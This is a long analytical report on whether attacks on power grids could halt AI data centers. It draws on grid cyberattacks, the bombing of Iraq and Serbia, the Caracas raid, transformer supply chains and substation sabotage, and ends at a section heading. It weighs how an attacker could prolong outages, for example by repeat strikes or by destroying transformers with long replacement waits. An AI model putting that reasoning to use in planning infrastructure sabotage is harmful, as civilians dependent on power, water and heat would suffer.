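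The plant was probably very small. *The Irish Times* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no report of an outage from any regulated power station operator. However, Zorz cites the *Telegraph* as saying that someone reported the incident to the center. Both can be true if the plant was too small for the rules to apply.

The four-day stoppage was the longest in any of the four operations, and much longer than either of the earlier Ukrainian blackouts. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days might even be a quick recovery, depending on how much of the plant the attack had affected. Yet the stoppage had no noticeable effect on Britain's power supply.

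A data center that relied on such a plant for on-site generation could have lost power for all four days. The British case therefore offers some support for the idea of attacking "nearby power plants", but only where the plant supplies the cluster directly. It is one poorly documented incident at a small facility, so it is weak evidence of how long a larger and better defended plant would stay offline.

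### Other incidents in late 2026

Electricity companies have reported further intrusions since then, mostly into business systems. WSB-TV's *Georgia Power says hackers accessed information from about 400,000 customer accounts* (2026) covers a data breach at a large American utility in October. The same month, an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at a Colorado electric cooperative, and a criminal group claimed to have stolen data, according to DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026). The reported harm in both cases was to customers' data and office services.

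A similar incident took place in Kyiv on 2 December 2026, but there the city was already short of electricity because of Russian strikes on the energy system. Hackers replaced the homepage of DTEK Kyiv Electricity Networks, which distributes the city's power, with propaganda. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*, reports no sign that the attack affected distribution. Residents use the site to look up when their power will be on, so the attack made it harder for them to plan around the shortage. Some had only two or three hours of power that day.

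### Why cyber operations added little in Ukraine

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity supply for years with missiles and drones, with far larger effects than anything its hackers achieved. The hackers have caused only one confirmed outage since the invasion, in October 2022. According to The Record, outages came daily that autumn and often left millions of people without water, heating or internet. *One of largest Russian attacks yet on Ukraine’s energy system* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Russia struck energy facilities more than 20 times in a single day in November 2026, forcing emergency blackouts in several regions.

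Many experts had expected cyberattacks to play a larger part. Zhora told AP in April 2022 that people had overestimated Russia's hackers. He said cyberattacks had played a small part because Ukraine had improved its defenses, attacks on the grid take a long time to prepare, and a country that is already bombing civilian targets has little need for covert methods. He was speaking for the defenders, six months before the October outage, so his reasons need checking against later events.

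**Better defense.** The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from April 2022, when defenders found the malware before it could take effect. ESET and Microsoft helped Ukraine, and US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, helped it find intruders in its networks. Hultquist also credits the Ukrainians for the October attack being so isolated. He says that Russian hackers kept trying, which is evidence against the idea that they had lost interest.

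But the defense was inconsistent. Zhora attributed the successful defense in April partly to luck. The hackers who attacked in October may have had access to the control system for up to three months, and Ukraine's cybersecurity agency later blamed a basic weakness in the victim's network design. Better defense probably reduced the number of successful attacks, but nobody can say by how much, because attempts that defenders stop early rarely become public.

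**Long preparation** has become a weaker explanation over time. The intruders in 2015 spent at least six months inside the Ukrainian companies' networks. Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have needed only two months to develop the part of its 2022 attack that acted on the control system. At the larger Polish plant, the attackers failed despite having nine months, but at the smaller one they began exploring the network on about 18 December and stopped the turbine eleven days later.

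Sandworm saved time in 2022 partly by leaving out many of the extra disruptions of 2015 and 2016, such as the attack on backup power. Proska and colleagues attribute this to the faster pace of wartime operations. Most of the omitted steps had made recovery harder, so an attacker who skips them can strike sooner but should expect a shorter blackout.

AI tools may speed up some of the work. CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote much of the wiper used against the Polish manufacturing company. But writing a wiper was never the slowest part, and a state would still have to learn how an AI cluster's utility runs its network.

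Preparation time also affects how often an attacker can strike. A missile crew can hit a new substation the next day with the same type of missile. Hackers reveal their presence when they use their access, and they may need to find another way in before attacking again. This makes a sustained cyber campaign difficult even if a single attack takes only two months to prepare.

The best explanation of why hacking added so little to Russia's campaign is that missiles did more damage. Missiles wreck equipment, whereas the October 2022 cyberattack most likely only opened breakers. An outage of a few hours may help a military operation that lasts a few hours, such as the American one in Caracas in January 2026, but it adds almost nothing to a bombing campaign that lasts for years. The missile strikes that October also made it impossible for outsiders to measure what the hackers had done.

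However, it explains only why hacking was less useful than bombing. It does not explain why hacking alone has not caused a long blackout. A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project without starting a war cannot fire missiles at the grid, so it is more like the attackers in Poland and Britain, where no customers lost power. Those attackers may not have wanted a blackout, and two cases are too few to show that a determined state would fail. But these cases mean that Russia's reliance on missiles cannot be the whole reason cyberattacks have had modest results.

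The public record is also incomplete. Mandiant described the October 2022 outage more than a year after it happened, the staff of a Polish plant mistook an attack for a contractor's error, and the British case became public through a newspaper. Other attacks have probably gone unreported or unrecognized. But a long blackout affecting many people would be hard to hide, so the missing cases are likely short outages, failed attempts or plant stoppages that customers never noticed.

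## Power cut during military operations: Iraq 1991, Serbia 1999 and Caracas 2026

The United States and its allies cut off electricity during the wars in Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, and American forces very probably did the same in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Officially, none of these attackers wanted a blackout lasting years. President George H. W. Bush asked for little permanent damage to Iraq's economy, NATO began in Serbia with a weapon that spared most of the equipment, and the Caracas blackout was needed only for a raid that took one night. These cases are therefore a better test than Russia's bombing of Ukraine of whether a state could cut a rival's power for as long as it needed and then let it come back.

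### Carbon-fiber munitions

In Iraq and Serbia the attackers first used carbon-fiber munitions, also called graphite or filament bombs. These scatter fine conductive threads over a substation or the outdoor yard of a power plant. The threads cause short circuits, which make the protection relays open the breakers. The equipment may survive undamaged, as the Irish Times' *Filament bombs are `psychological' weapons* explains, but crews have to clean off the threads before switching it back on.

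Crews have to clean off the threads, so such an outage should last longer than one in which hackers only open breakers, but the crews need no new parts. According to Slate's *A Bomb That Drops Spools of Wire?*, the United States uses the weapon when it wants to limit long-term damage to civilian infrastructure, and clearing the threads can take just a few days.

### Iraq, January and February 1991

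Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraq on 17 January 1991, and the power grid was one of its first targets. The planners wanted to force Iraq's leaders, air defenses and communications onto backup power, and to hinder the production and storage of chemical and biological weapons. Some also hoped that blackouts in Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's hold on the population.

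In the Los Angeles Times' *Gossamer Helps Black Out Baghdad* (1991), Iraqi plant managers described two attacks. On 17 January a shiny, gossamer-like material fell on power lines and substations and shorted out nearly the whole system. The managers did not know what it was, but Slate identifies it as very thin carbon wire that cruise missiles released just above the plants. On 19 January missiles hit the Doura plant, Baghdad's most important power source, and wrecked its turbine hall. An engineer at the smaller Taji plant said the missiles that came after the wire killed two people there and injured nine. The article mentions no casualties from the wire.

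The managers were speaking on an official tour in wartime, but the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), by a team under the Johns Hopkins professor Eliot Cohen, supports the outline of their account. It found that most of the generators and turbines at Doura, Taji and two other plants survived the first attacks. The plants had lost only their connection to the grid. By the time staff had dealt with that, further bombing had damaged the machinery, and the plants delivered no more power for the rest of the war.

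According to the survey, the coalition hit 18 power plants and nine transformer stations in 43 days. The attacks put almost 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity out of action by damaging plants or cutting them off from the grid. Griffith, an American officer who later wrote a history of attacks on power systems, puts the loss at about 97 percent, with capacity falling from 9,500 megawatts to under 300. The two figures probably measure different things. The remaining 12 percent in the survey's figure belonged to small plants that the coalition had not bombed, but these could supply only their own neighborhoods because transformers and switching yards were damaged.

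Iraqi engineers added to the power losses from coalition bombing by shutting down plants themselves. The manager of the 840-megawatt Nasiriyah plant disconnected it on 19 January, although it could still have run. Others shut down their plants to protect them from disturbances on the failing grid, or because they hoped the bombers would not attack an idle plant.

### Why the damage went beyond the plan

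Coalition planners wanted pilots to aim at transformers, switching yards and control buildings, and to spare boilers and generators so that Iraq could recover sooner after the war. But pilots hit boilers and generator halls about as often as transformers and switching yards. The Air Force survey gives several reasons. The written guidance did not reach every unit until early February, and targeting officers had learned to prefer large buildings as aiming points. Commanders also often sent aircraft back because they could not tell from early reconnaissance whether a plant had stopped. According to the survey, the bombing probably did more damage than the coalition needed.

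*Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* (Gellman, 1991) reports a less innocent explanation from planners, who said they had intended to damage facilities that Iraq could not repair without foreign help. Colonel John Warden, one of the Air Force's leading strategists, said the coalition could offer to fix the electricity once Hussein agreed to its demands: "It gives us long-term leverage." American analysts expected a transformer or switching yard to take about a year to repair even with Western assistance, and a generator hall about five years.

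Both accounts may be accurate about different officers. A planner who wanted leverage could also have followed the guidance exactly, because losing a transformer for a year also puts pressure on the other side.

Warden wanted to trade electricity for compliance, and a state that cuts power to AI data centers might try the same. His plan failed in Iraq. Hussein stayed in office and kept defying the United Nations, and Iraqi engineers repaired the grid without foreign help.

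### Who kept the lights on in Baghdad

Griffith saw some of the results while Iraq held him as a prisoner of war in Baghdad from late January to early March 1991. Most of the places where his captors kept him had no electricity. But the underground headquarters of military intelligence had light, heating, ventilation and a working kitchen, and the power never failed during his several visits over two weeks. At a regional headquarters of the intelligence service, where guards ran a generator, he rode an elevator down to his cell.

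One prisoner's observations cover only a few buildings, but they fit the other evidence. The Air Force survey found no hard evidence that the blackout had hampered the leadership or changed popular attitudes. Drawing partly on his own inspection of bomb sites, Arkin (1997) concludes in *Baghdad* that the bombing of the capital had little identifiable military effect and mostly affected civilians. The Defense Department, however, told Congress that losing primary power in the first days had helped reduce Iraq's ability to respond to attacks. The outage could have impaired radars and telephone exchanges even if the most important bunkers never went dark.

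During a regional blackout, a government gives its generators and fuel to whatever it values most. If it regards an AI cluster as a national priority, the cluster may be the last thing to shut down.

### How long Iraq took to recover

The manager of the Doura plant expected rebuilding to take at least three years. Nearly four months after the war, according to Gellman, Iraq's generating capacity was only 20 to 25 percent of its prewar level. That is roughly 1,800 to 2,400 megawatts, less than half the peak demand of 1990. Pentagon analysts compared this to the country's capacity in 1920.

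After that, the repairs went faster than the Americans had expected. By mid-1992 Baghdad's main plant was reportedly working at 90 percent of its prewar capacity, and the capital got through a very hot summer without a blackout. The Air Force survey, which takes this from a London newspaper, treats it as evidence that the damage had not been excessive. However, the survey also notes that the government rebuilt Baghdad first, so the capital's recovery is weak evidence of recovery in provincial towns. Iraq also started with unusually large spare capacity. Its highest demand before the war was about 5,160 megawatts, which it could meet with little more than half its plants. A country with less spare capacity would have needed more complete repairs to end the shortages.

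### Deaths from failed water and sanitation

Few Iraqi civilians died directly from the bombs, given the size of the campaign. Greenpeace put the number at 2,278, and Arkin, who worked for the group, called the strategic bombing "clean." Many more people seem to have died later from disease. Without electricity, Iraq could not purify water or treat sewage, and raw sewage contaminated the drinking water. In May 1991 a public health team from Harvard reported sharp increases in gastroenteritis, cholera, typhoid and malnutrition among children.

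Three estimates of the deaths appear in most accounts:

- The Harvard team projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year from the delayed effects of the bombing.
- Arkin estimated 70,000 to 90,000 civilian deaths above the normal rate from April to December 1991.
- Beth Osborne Daponte of the US Census Bureau put the deaths from the war's indirect effects on health at 111,000.

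The Harvard figure is a forecast made within three months of the ceasefire. Its accuracy depends on how quickly water, fuel and medical supplies recovered, which nobody could know in May. It covers only young children, and the team attributed the predicted deaths to the loss of fuel and transport links as well as electricity. Later writers, including Griffith, sometimes list it next to estimates of deaths that had already happened, which makes it look like a count.

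Arkin's estimate has a better basis because it comes from a survey of households after the war. The excess was the death rate in the later months minus the rate in January 1991. January was a poor baseline because economic sanctions had been in force for months and the bombing began halfway through the month. If deaths were already above normal, the method would understate the excess. A household survey also depends on people's memory of dates, and it misses families that had fled or died. The sample size is unclear too. The Air Force survey gives it as about 90,000 households, but this may be a mistake, since surveying that many would be an enormous undertaking in a country that had just lost a war, and the number matches the upper end of the death estimate.

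Daponte's total covers the indirect health effects of the whole war, so it cannot show how many people would have lived if the coalition had not bombed the power plants. The other two estimates have the same problem. Sanctions, an uprising, its brutal suppression and the bombing of bridges and refineries all came within a few months of the blackout, and each could have killed people through hunger or disease.

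The Air Force survey replies to the critics mainly by disputing who was to blame. It notes that Hussein had seized Kuwait, gave party officials priority for goods, and refused the UN's conditions for selling oil to buy food and medicine. Those are reasonable objections to holding the bombers solely responsible, but they do not show that fewer people died, and the survey gives no estimate of its own. Its point about quick repairs is weaker still, because the evidence for a working grid in Baghdad dates from mid-1992, after the months in which Arkin's excess deaths occurred.

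There is therefore good evidence for the link from electricity to water to disease, but the number of deaths is uncertain. Tens of thousands of people plausibly died, perhaps more than 100,000, but nobody has shown how many of these deaths were due to the loss of electricity. An attacker who counts only the casualties at the power station would miss nearly all of the harm, since even the lowest estimate of the death toll is about 30 times the number of civilians Greenpeace thought the bombs killed directly.

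### Serbia, May 1999

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, withdraw his forces from Kosovo. At first, it largely avoided hitting the national grid. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air war, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would have "turned the lights out" in Belgrade at the start.

Late on 2 May 1999, NATO aircraft dropped carbon-fiber munitions on five transformer stations at the same time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*, and about 70 percent of Serbia lost power. The Los Angeles Times' *Despite Russian’s Visit, Clinton Firm on Kosovo* reported that NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said the alliance now had "its finger on the light switch" and could turn the power off whenever it wanted.

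Serbian engineers began restoring power within hours. By midday on 3 May they had restored nearly half of Belgrade's power and water. The grid then failed again because people ignored appeals to leave ovens and water heaters off. Later that day the power company said most of Serbia had electricity, though the supply was not yet stable, according to *Yugoslavia* (1999), a dispatch from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The engineers reported little material damage.

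The blackout harmed civilians only briefly. Hospitals ran on generators, and many canceled all but emergency operations. Ten of Belgrade's 12 largest bakeries baked no bread overnight. The city's deputy mayor called the blackout "as good as a death threat" for dialysis patients and babies in incubators, though the newspaper reports no such deaths.

NATO used the filaments again over the following weeks, but the Serbian crews got faster at removing them. *Warplanes* (2000), from the military news site StrategyPage, reports that they needed about 15 hours after the first attack and about four hours after each later one. Shea was right that NATO could turn off the lights when it liked, but with repairs taking four hours, it would have had to hit the same stations six times a day to keep them off continuously.

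In late May NATO turned to high explosives. Bennett and Coll (1999), in *NATO Warplanes Jolt Yugoslav Power Grid*, describe three consecutive nights of attacks on Serbia's five major transmission stations, with damage that could take weeks to repair. American officials estimated that about 80 percent of Serbia had lost power. Pentagon and NATO officials said openly that they wanted to shut the grid down more completely and for longer than before. They said the aim was to disrupt Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, but Bennett and Coll thought alliance leaders also hoped to turn the public against Milosevic.

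The explosives also did more harm to civilians. Yugoslav media reported that water reserves in Belgrade had fallen below 10 percent, according to RFE/RL (1999). But the blackout was uneven. After another night of raids on 27 May, the power company restored supply to hospitals, bakeries and other priority customers in the capital by noon, Democracy Now! reported. By the end of the war, NATO had destroyed 35 percent of Serbia's electric power capacity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force*.

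So explosives did not guarantee a continuous blackout for every customer. While parts of the network still worked, operators could choose who got electricity first, and in 1999 they chose hospitals and bakeries. A government that feared losing an AI race might supply data centers first.

### Caracas, 3 January 2026

American forces entered Caracas early on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Donald Trump said afterward that "a certain expertise" had largely turned off the city's lights. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped by "layering different effects." Neither man said hackers had caused the blackout, but most early coverage interpreted their remarks that way.

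The most direct claim comes from unnamed American officials. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* says they told the *New York Times* that hackers working for the United States shut off power in Caracas and could restore it within a few minutes. By their account, most residents noticed little disruption, but some neighborhoods near the military base where the Americans captured Maduro had no power for up to 36 hours.

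If this is right, the operation came closer than any earlier case to what advocates of cutting power to AI data centers imagine, an outage that the attacker can end at will. However, the officials offered no technical evidence, and the Pentagon has not confirmed their account.

The evidence of physical damage is much better. From 5 January onward, videos and photographs showed bullet holes, leaking oil and wrecked equipment at substations in the city. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) reports at least three damaged sites, one of them inside the Fuerte Tiuna military complex. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, confirmed the sites' locations and found that the attackers had used heavy weapons and explosives. Venezuela's government blamed missiles.

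Engineers and former officers who saw the footage told CyberScoop that this damage alone could explain the blackouts. Patrick Miller, who runs an industrial security consultancy, asked why anyone who was going to shoot up substations would also need a cyberattack.

Others saw signs of hacking. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* reports that the lights went out only in areas where the operation took place, and that several substations had power again within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, argued that bombed equipment would not have come back so quickly. The fast recovery is some evidence of hacking, but operators can sometimes restore power to customers by routing it around a wrecked substation. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, pointed out that spies or local accomplices could have flipped switches by hand.

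Carbon-fiber munitions are a third possible cause of the Caracas outages. *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defense institute RUSI, treats their use as a possibility in one passage and almost as a fact in another, without giving evidence for either. In Serbia, even practiced crews needed about four hours to clear the threads, so these munitions are unlikely to have caused the outages that ended within minutes, but they could have caused some of the longer ones.

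The size of the blackout is unclear. Trump's words suggest that most of Caracas went dark, but CyberScoop found no sign of this in social media posts or news reports. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer now in Spain, said her colleagues in Venezuela had seen very few areas lose power. It returned within minutes in some and after a couple of hours in others.

The different outage lengths are easiest to explain if the Americans used more than one method. Opening breakers, remotely or by hand, could have caused the outages that lasted minutes. Physical damage is the most likely cause of the 36-hour outages, especially since one of the wrecked substations stood inside a military complex and the longest outages were near the base. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers may have cut the power first to help more of the missiles get through. Earl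 Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, thought the physical damage was meant to stop the Venezuelans from restoring power quickly.

The physical attack is close to certain, but the cyberattack is plausible and unproven. Venezuela's grid was already in poor condition, and in 2019 a blackout that most experts blamed on decay cut power to at least 18 states. An executive at Dragos told Axios that the state power company may lack the data to identify the cause of the 2026 outage.

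### Keeping the power off

The temporary methods worked when the attacker needed only a short outage. A few minutes or hours may have been enough for the raid in Caracas, since the Americans left the same night. In Iraq and Serbia the attackers wanted the power to stay off because the war went on. The coalition in Iraq followed the filaments with missiles after two days, while NATO waited about three weeks in Serbia. In Caracas the Americans seem to have used destructive weapons on the same night, if Shockley is right about their purpose.

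The coalition also had to repeat attacks that destroyed equipment. It hit most Iraqi power plants two to five times, and a thermal plant at Basra 13 times. When workers restarted generators at a hydroelectric station near Samarra in late January, aircraft came back and bombed it. The coalition could do this because it controlled the sky and was already at war, whereas a saboteur in peacetime may get only one chance.

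Griffith also describes two older campaigns with similar results. In June 1952, American aircraft eliminated about 90 percent of North Korea's power in four days and blacked out the country for two weeks, but the war lasted another year. In 1967, American aircraft destroyed 85 percent of North Vietnam's generating capacity, but the government kept its most important users supplied with some 2,000 portable generators. Griffith concludes that such attacks in limited wars usually cut the power but fail to change the enemy's policy. Serbia may be an exception, because Milosevic gave in in June 1999, but NATO had also bombed bridges, refineries and factories, so nobody can isolate the effect of the blackouts.

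A state trying to stop an AI project might care only about how long the machines stay off, not whether the rival government changes its mind. In these three cases, there is no good evidence that temporary methods alone kept the power off for more than about two days.

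## What makes an outage last for months

Wrecked machinery kept the power off far longer in Iraq than opened breakers did in Ukraine or carbon-fiber threads did in Serbia. Utilities can repair some physical damage faster because they keep wire, poles and cable joints in stock. Large power transformers are the main exception. If no spare fits, the utility has to order a new one, which can take years.

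### Why large transformers take so long to replace

Utilities order each large power transformer for a particular place on the network. Its coils have to match the voltages on both sides and the power it will carry. The steel tank that holds the core and coils, usually in oil that insulates and cools them, has to fit the site and the roads leading to it. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 units per design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026). Factories therefore have little reason to keep finished transformers in stock, and a neighboring utility may not own one that fits.

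The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers and has only one domestic producer of the special steel used in their cores, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (2026).

Recent estimates of the wait run from two to four years:

| Source | Equipment | Wait for a new unit |
|---|---|---|
| IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), a worldwide industry survey | Large power transformers | Up to 4 years |
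| Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, in *Mind the gap*, from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, on the United States in mid-2025 | Power transformers | 128 weeks on average |
| The same analysis | Step-up transformers, which raise the voltage at power plants | 143 weeks on average |
| Jereza (2026), in *Strengthening America’s Grid Supply Chain*, from the US Department of Energy | Critical grid equipment | 2 years or more |

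The estimates are compatible because four years is the upper end and 128 weeks (about two and a half years) is an average. Analysts at the consultancy PwC give the same four-year maximum (pv magazine, 2026).

The average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, also found waits above 120 weeks in 2024 and a further rise in 2025, according to 中财网. Boucher and colleagues found that the average fell by ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025, but one better quarter is little evidence of a lasting improvement. In August 2026, Jereza, who heads the department's Office of Electricity, still described waits of two years or more.

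Prices have risen too, though estimates of the increase vary more. Congressional Research Service (2026) figures show a rise of roughly 40 percent from 2020 to 2024 after inflation. Power Magazine, using Wood Mackenzie's data, gives 77 percent since 2019. Inflation may explain much of the gap, since American consumer prices rose by about a fifth from 2020 to 2024, which would turn a 40 percent real increase into nearly 70 percent. Jereza's claim that some transformers cost four to nine times as much as five years ago probably describes extreme cases. The price would hardly deter a government or a large AI company that wanted its power back. The wait is the bigger problem, because even a buyer willing to pay more cannot easily get a free slot in a factory.

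The transformer shortage is likely to ease slowly. Boucher and colleagues expect the American shortfall of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030. The Department of Energy plans a program of up to $375 million that it hopes will cut lead times for critical components by up to 10 percent. A 10 percent cut would save about 13 weeks for an average power transformer, leaving a wait of more than two years.

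### How utilities shorten the wait

An outage should last no longer than the wait for a new transformer, and most end far sooner. Operators first try to reroute power around the damage. This often works in a city with many lines, but it may not help a data center much if it depends on a single dedicated substation.

If rerouting fails, the utility looks for a spare transformer. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) found that some American utilities keep no spare large transformers because of the cost of buying and moving them. Others share spares through industry schemes, and GAO asked the Department of Energy to help more utilities join. It also asked the department for a plan to deal with the transformer shortage. That recommendation was still open when the department wrote to GAO about its progress in May 2026.

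Some spare transformers are designed to be moved and installed quickly. In a 2012 demonstration, the US Department of Homeland Security and its industry partners moved three of them from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. These units are a temporary fix, and a utility needs one with the right voltage and capacity, but they can cut the wait from years to days.

Engineers can also repair a damaged transformer or salvage parts from an old one. Jereza's planned program would promote such refurbishment and reuse. Ukraine has needed salvage on a larger scale, and in 2025 the European Union finished shipping it a disused Lithuanian power station in pieces.

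An AI company might be able to avoid a long wait by diverting a transformer from another of its sites. Data center developers already compete with power companies for transformer manufacturing slots, according to pv magazine. A company building several similar sites may have a suitable transformer on order or at an unfinished site, and could send it to the cluster that has lost power, delaying the unfinished site instead. This depends on how closely the designs match, but a developer that repeats one design across many sites is better placed than a utility whose transformers are nearly all different.

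### Metcalf, Moore County and Berlin

Three attacks outside war show how loosely the amount of damage is related to the length of the blackout.

On 16 April 2013, unknown gunmen fired on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. Repairs cost more than $15 million and took 27 days. Operators prevented a large blackout by rerouting power and asking nearby plants to generate more.

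The attack in Moore County, North Carolina, did less damage but had a much larger effect on the public. On the evening of 3 December 2022, somebody shot at two substations there, and about 45,000 customers lost power. Duke Energy, the local utility, took four days to restore power to all of them. An 87-year-old woman died after her oxygen machine lost power, and the state medical examiner classified her death as a homicide.

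Arsonists burned high-voltage cables in Berlin on 3 January 2026. About 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the southwest of the city lost electricity in freezing weather, and many also lost their heating. Crews built a temporary connection and restored power to the last customers on 7 January. A left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility.

The main difference between Metcalf and the other two attacks was that operators at Metcalf could send power by another route, so customers barely noticed the loss of 17 transformers. The other two attacks did less damage but left tens of thousands of people without electricity for four days.

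An AI cluster that depended entirely on transformers like those at Metcalf, with no other power route and no spares, might have stayed off the grid for the 27 days that repairs took. That is far longer than any blackout hackers have caused, but only about a seventh of the six-month delay that Delaney requires. The bullets left the Metcalf transformers repairable, and repairing them took much less time than ordering new ones would have. An attacker who wants a delay of many months would need to cause worse damage.

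The attackers in all three cases seem to have been individuals or small groups, and none of them struck the same equipment again during the repairs. A state at war can attack with much larger forces and hit equipment again while it is being repaired, and Russia has done both in Ukraine.

### Russia's campaign against Ukraine's grid

Russia began its mass strikes on Ukraine's power system on 10 October 2022. Within six weeks, Ukraine's prime minister said that almost half the system was out of action. On 23 November, missiles caused a widespread failure that disconnected every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control from the grid. Operators began reconnecting the plants the next day. Even a near-total collapse could therefore be short if enough equipment survived for operators to rebuild the network around the damaged parts.

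The shortage of power lasted much longer than the collapse. In 2024 Russia concentrated more on power stations, and Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity between March and May. That September, in a separate report on Ukraine, the International Energy Agency warned that supply could fall short of peak winter demand by up to 6 gigawatts, or nearly a third. Rerouting electricity cannot make up for such a loss because too little is being generated, so operators have to ration it.

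Under rationing, most customers lose power for part of the day, week after week. The hours without power vary with the weather, the latest strikes and the progress of repairs. Outages in Kyiv became extreme in autumn 2026.

A new series of strikes began in late September 2026, shortly before the heating season. Culverwell (2026), in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack*, describes the 3 November assault as the biggest on the energy system that year, with one of the largest waves of ballistic missiles that officials had recorded. The Ukrainian news digest h.ua's *Російські атаки спричинили знеструмлення в 12 областях України* (2026) counts 128 attacks on the electricity, oil and gas industries in one week, and 219 cases of damage or destruction. At the end of that week, some customers in 12 regions had no power. Damage to a substation had also forced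 the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant to reduce its output, although the plant could still run.

Four days later, the grid operator was keeping all-day blackouts in force in parts of the country (Zoria, *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*, 2026). Some families in Kyiv were going without electricity for up to 20 hours at a time (h.ua, *Росія посилила атаки на енергетику України*, 2026). Officials warned that people needed at least four hours of power a day for tolerable living conditions, but by early December some Kyiv residents were getting less.

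Ukrainian crews have four years of practice and can repair a great deal in a quiet week, but Russia has slowed them by hitting the same places again. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. Workers also have to stop for air raid alerts, and a drone wounded three of the grid operator's staff in the Sumy region. Protective structures around the equipment reduce the damage but cannot prevent all of it.

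These conditions explain why published peacetime repair times are a poor guide to outages in Ukraine. A transformer that takes four weeks to repair would never return to service if a missile hit it every three weeks. Repeated attacks kept the power off, as they did in Iraq in 1991.

**Heating and water.** Ukrainian cities need electricity for heating and water as well as light. Many apartment buildings get their heat from central plants, which need power to pump hot water to them. After a strike on 9 January 2026, about 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total, lost heating in severe frost. Another strike eleven days later cut off more than 5,600, including many that crews had only just reconnected. The mayor said that 600,000 people left the city that month. Mukhina reported that Kyiv also lost its water supply during the attack of 3 November 2026.

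Officials can count cold buildings within hours, but the health effects of an outage are much harder to measure. Hospitals have generators, so the greater danger may be to people at home who are old, ill or dependent on medical equipment. These people also face bombing, displacement and interrupted medical care, so it is hard to tell what made someone sick. Iraq's death estimates have the same problem. The Ukrainian evidence shows severe hardship for millions of people, but it does not support a death toll for the blackouts alone. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants over the strikes of the first winter.

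An AI cluster in Ukraine would probably have had an unreliable power supply for much of the campaign, with some weeks far worse than others. Industrial customers have faced both hourly blackouts and limits on how much power they can draw. Both were still in force in parts of the country on 26 November 2026, according to h.ua's *Обстріли енергетичної інфраструктури знеструмили споживачів у семи областях України* (2026). The government could have exempted a cluster it considered vital, leaving less power for everyone else.

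Ukraine is the best evidence that an attacker can keep electricity scarce for months, even when the defender has skilled repair crews and foreign help. Russia needed hundreds of missiles and drones, repeated attacks on the same sites and an open war to do it. Disabling one data center would take far fewer weapons than forcing a country to ration power, but the attacker would still have to destroy equipment and probably return to destroy the replacement.

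### Whether a cyberattack could do the same

In principle, hackers can break machinery. In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory ran the Aurora generator test for the US Department of Homeland Security. They sent remote commands to equipment connected to a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator. The generator shook, smoked and stopped, too badly damaged to run again. CNN broadcast a video of the test that September.

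Aurora showed that commands alone could wreck power equipment. It is much weaker evidence that hackers could cause a blackout lasting months. The researchers chose the machine, controlled the conditions and faced no defenders. A large power station also produces several hundred times as much electricity as the test generator, and a utility can replace a small diesel generator far more easily than a custom-built transformer.

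Attackers have since damaged machinery outside the laboratory. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of that one site. Centrifuges are small machines that Iran could build in large numbers, so it replaced the broken ones, and the attack delayed the enrichment program without stopping it.

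The attacks on protection relays near Kyiv in 2016 and in Poland in 2025 left the grid's power equipment intact. No publicly known cyberattack has destroyed a large power transformer.

That record could mean that attackers can't do lasting damage or that they haven't wanted to. States that can damage a rival's grid may be saving the capability for a war. Few grid attacks seem to have aimed at lasting damage, so there are too few failures to show that it can't be done. Attackers also have better tools than they did in 2016. A careful government should therefore treat a destructive cyberattack on its grid as possible.

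A state planning to stop an AI project needs stronger evidence than that, because it would be relying on a kind of attack that has never worked on a real grid, against equipment whose protection it probably could not test in advance. If the attack failed, the rival would lose power for a few hours and learn that somebody had been in its network. If it succeeded, the rival would have a wrecked transformer, perhaps with a two-year wait for a new one, and might see the attack as little different from a bombing.

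## Whether a data center goes dark when the grid does

A wrecked transformer stops an AI cluster only if the site has no other source of electricity. Conventional data centers, which run websites, banking and cloud storage, usually have backup batteries and diesel generators. AI sites vary much more. One of the largest has no backup for its AI chips, while a few others generate their own power and could probably keep running through a regional blackout.

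### The first minute

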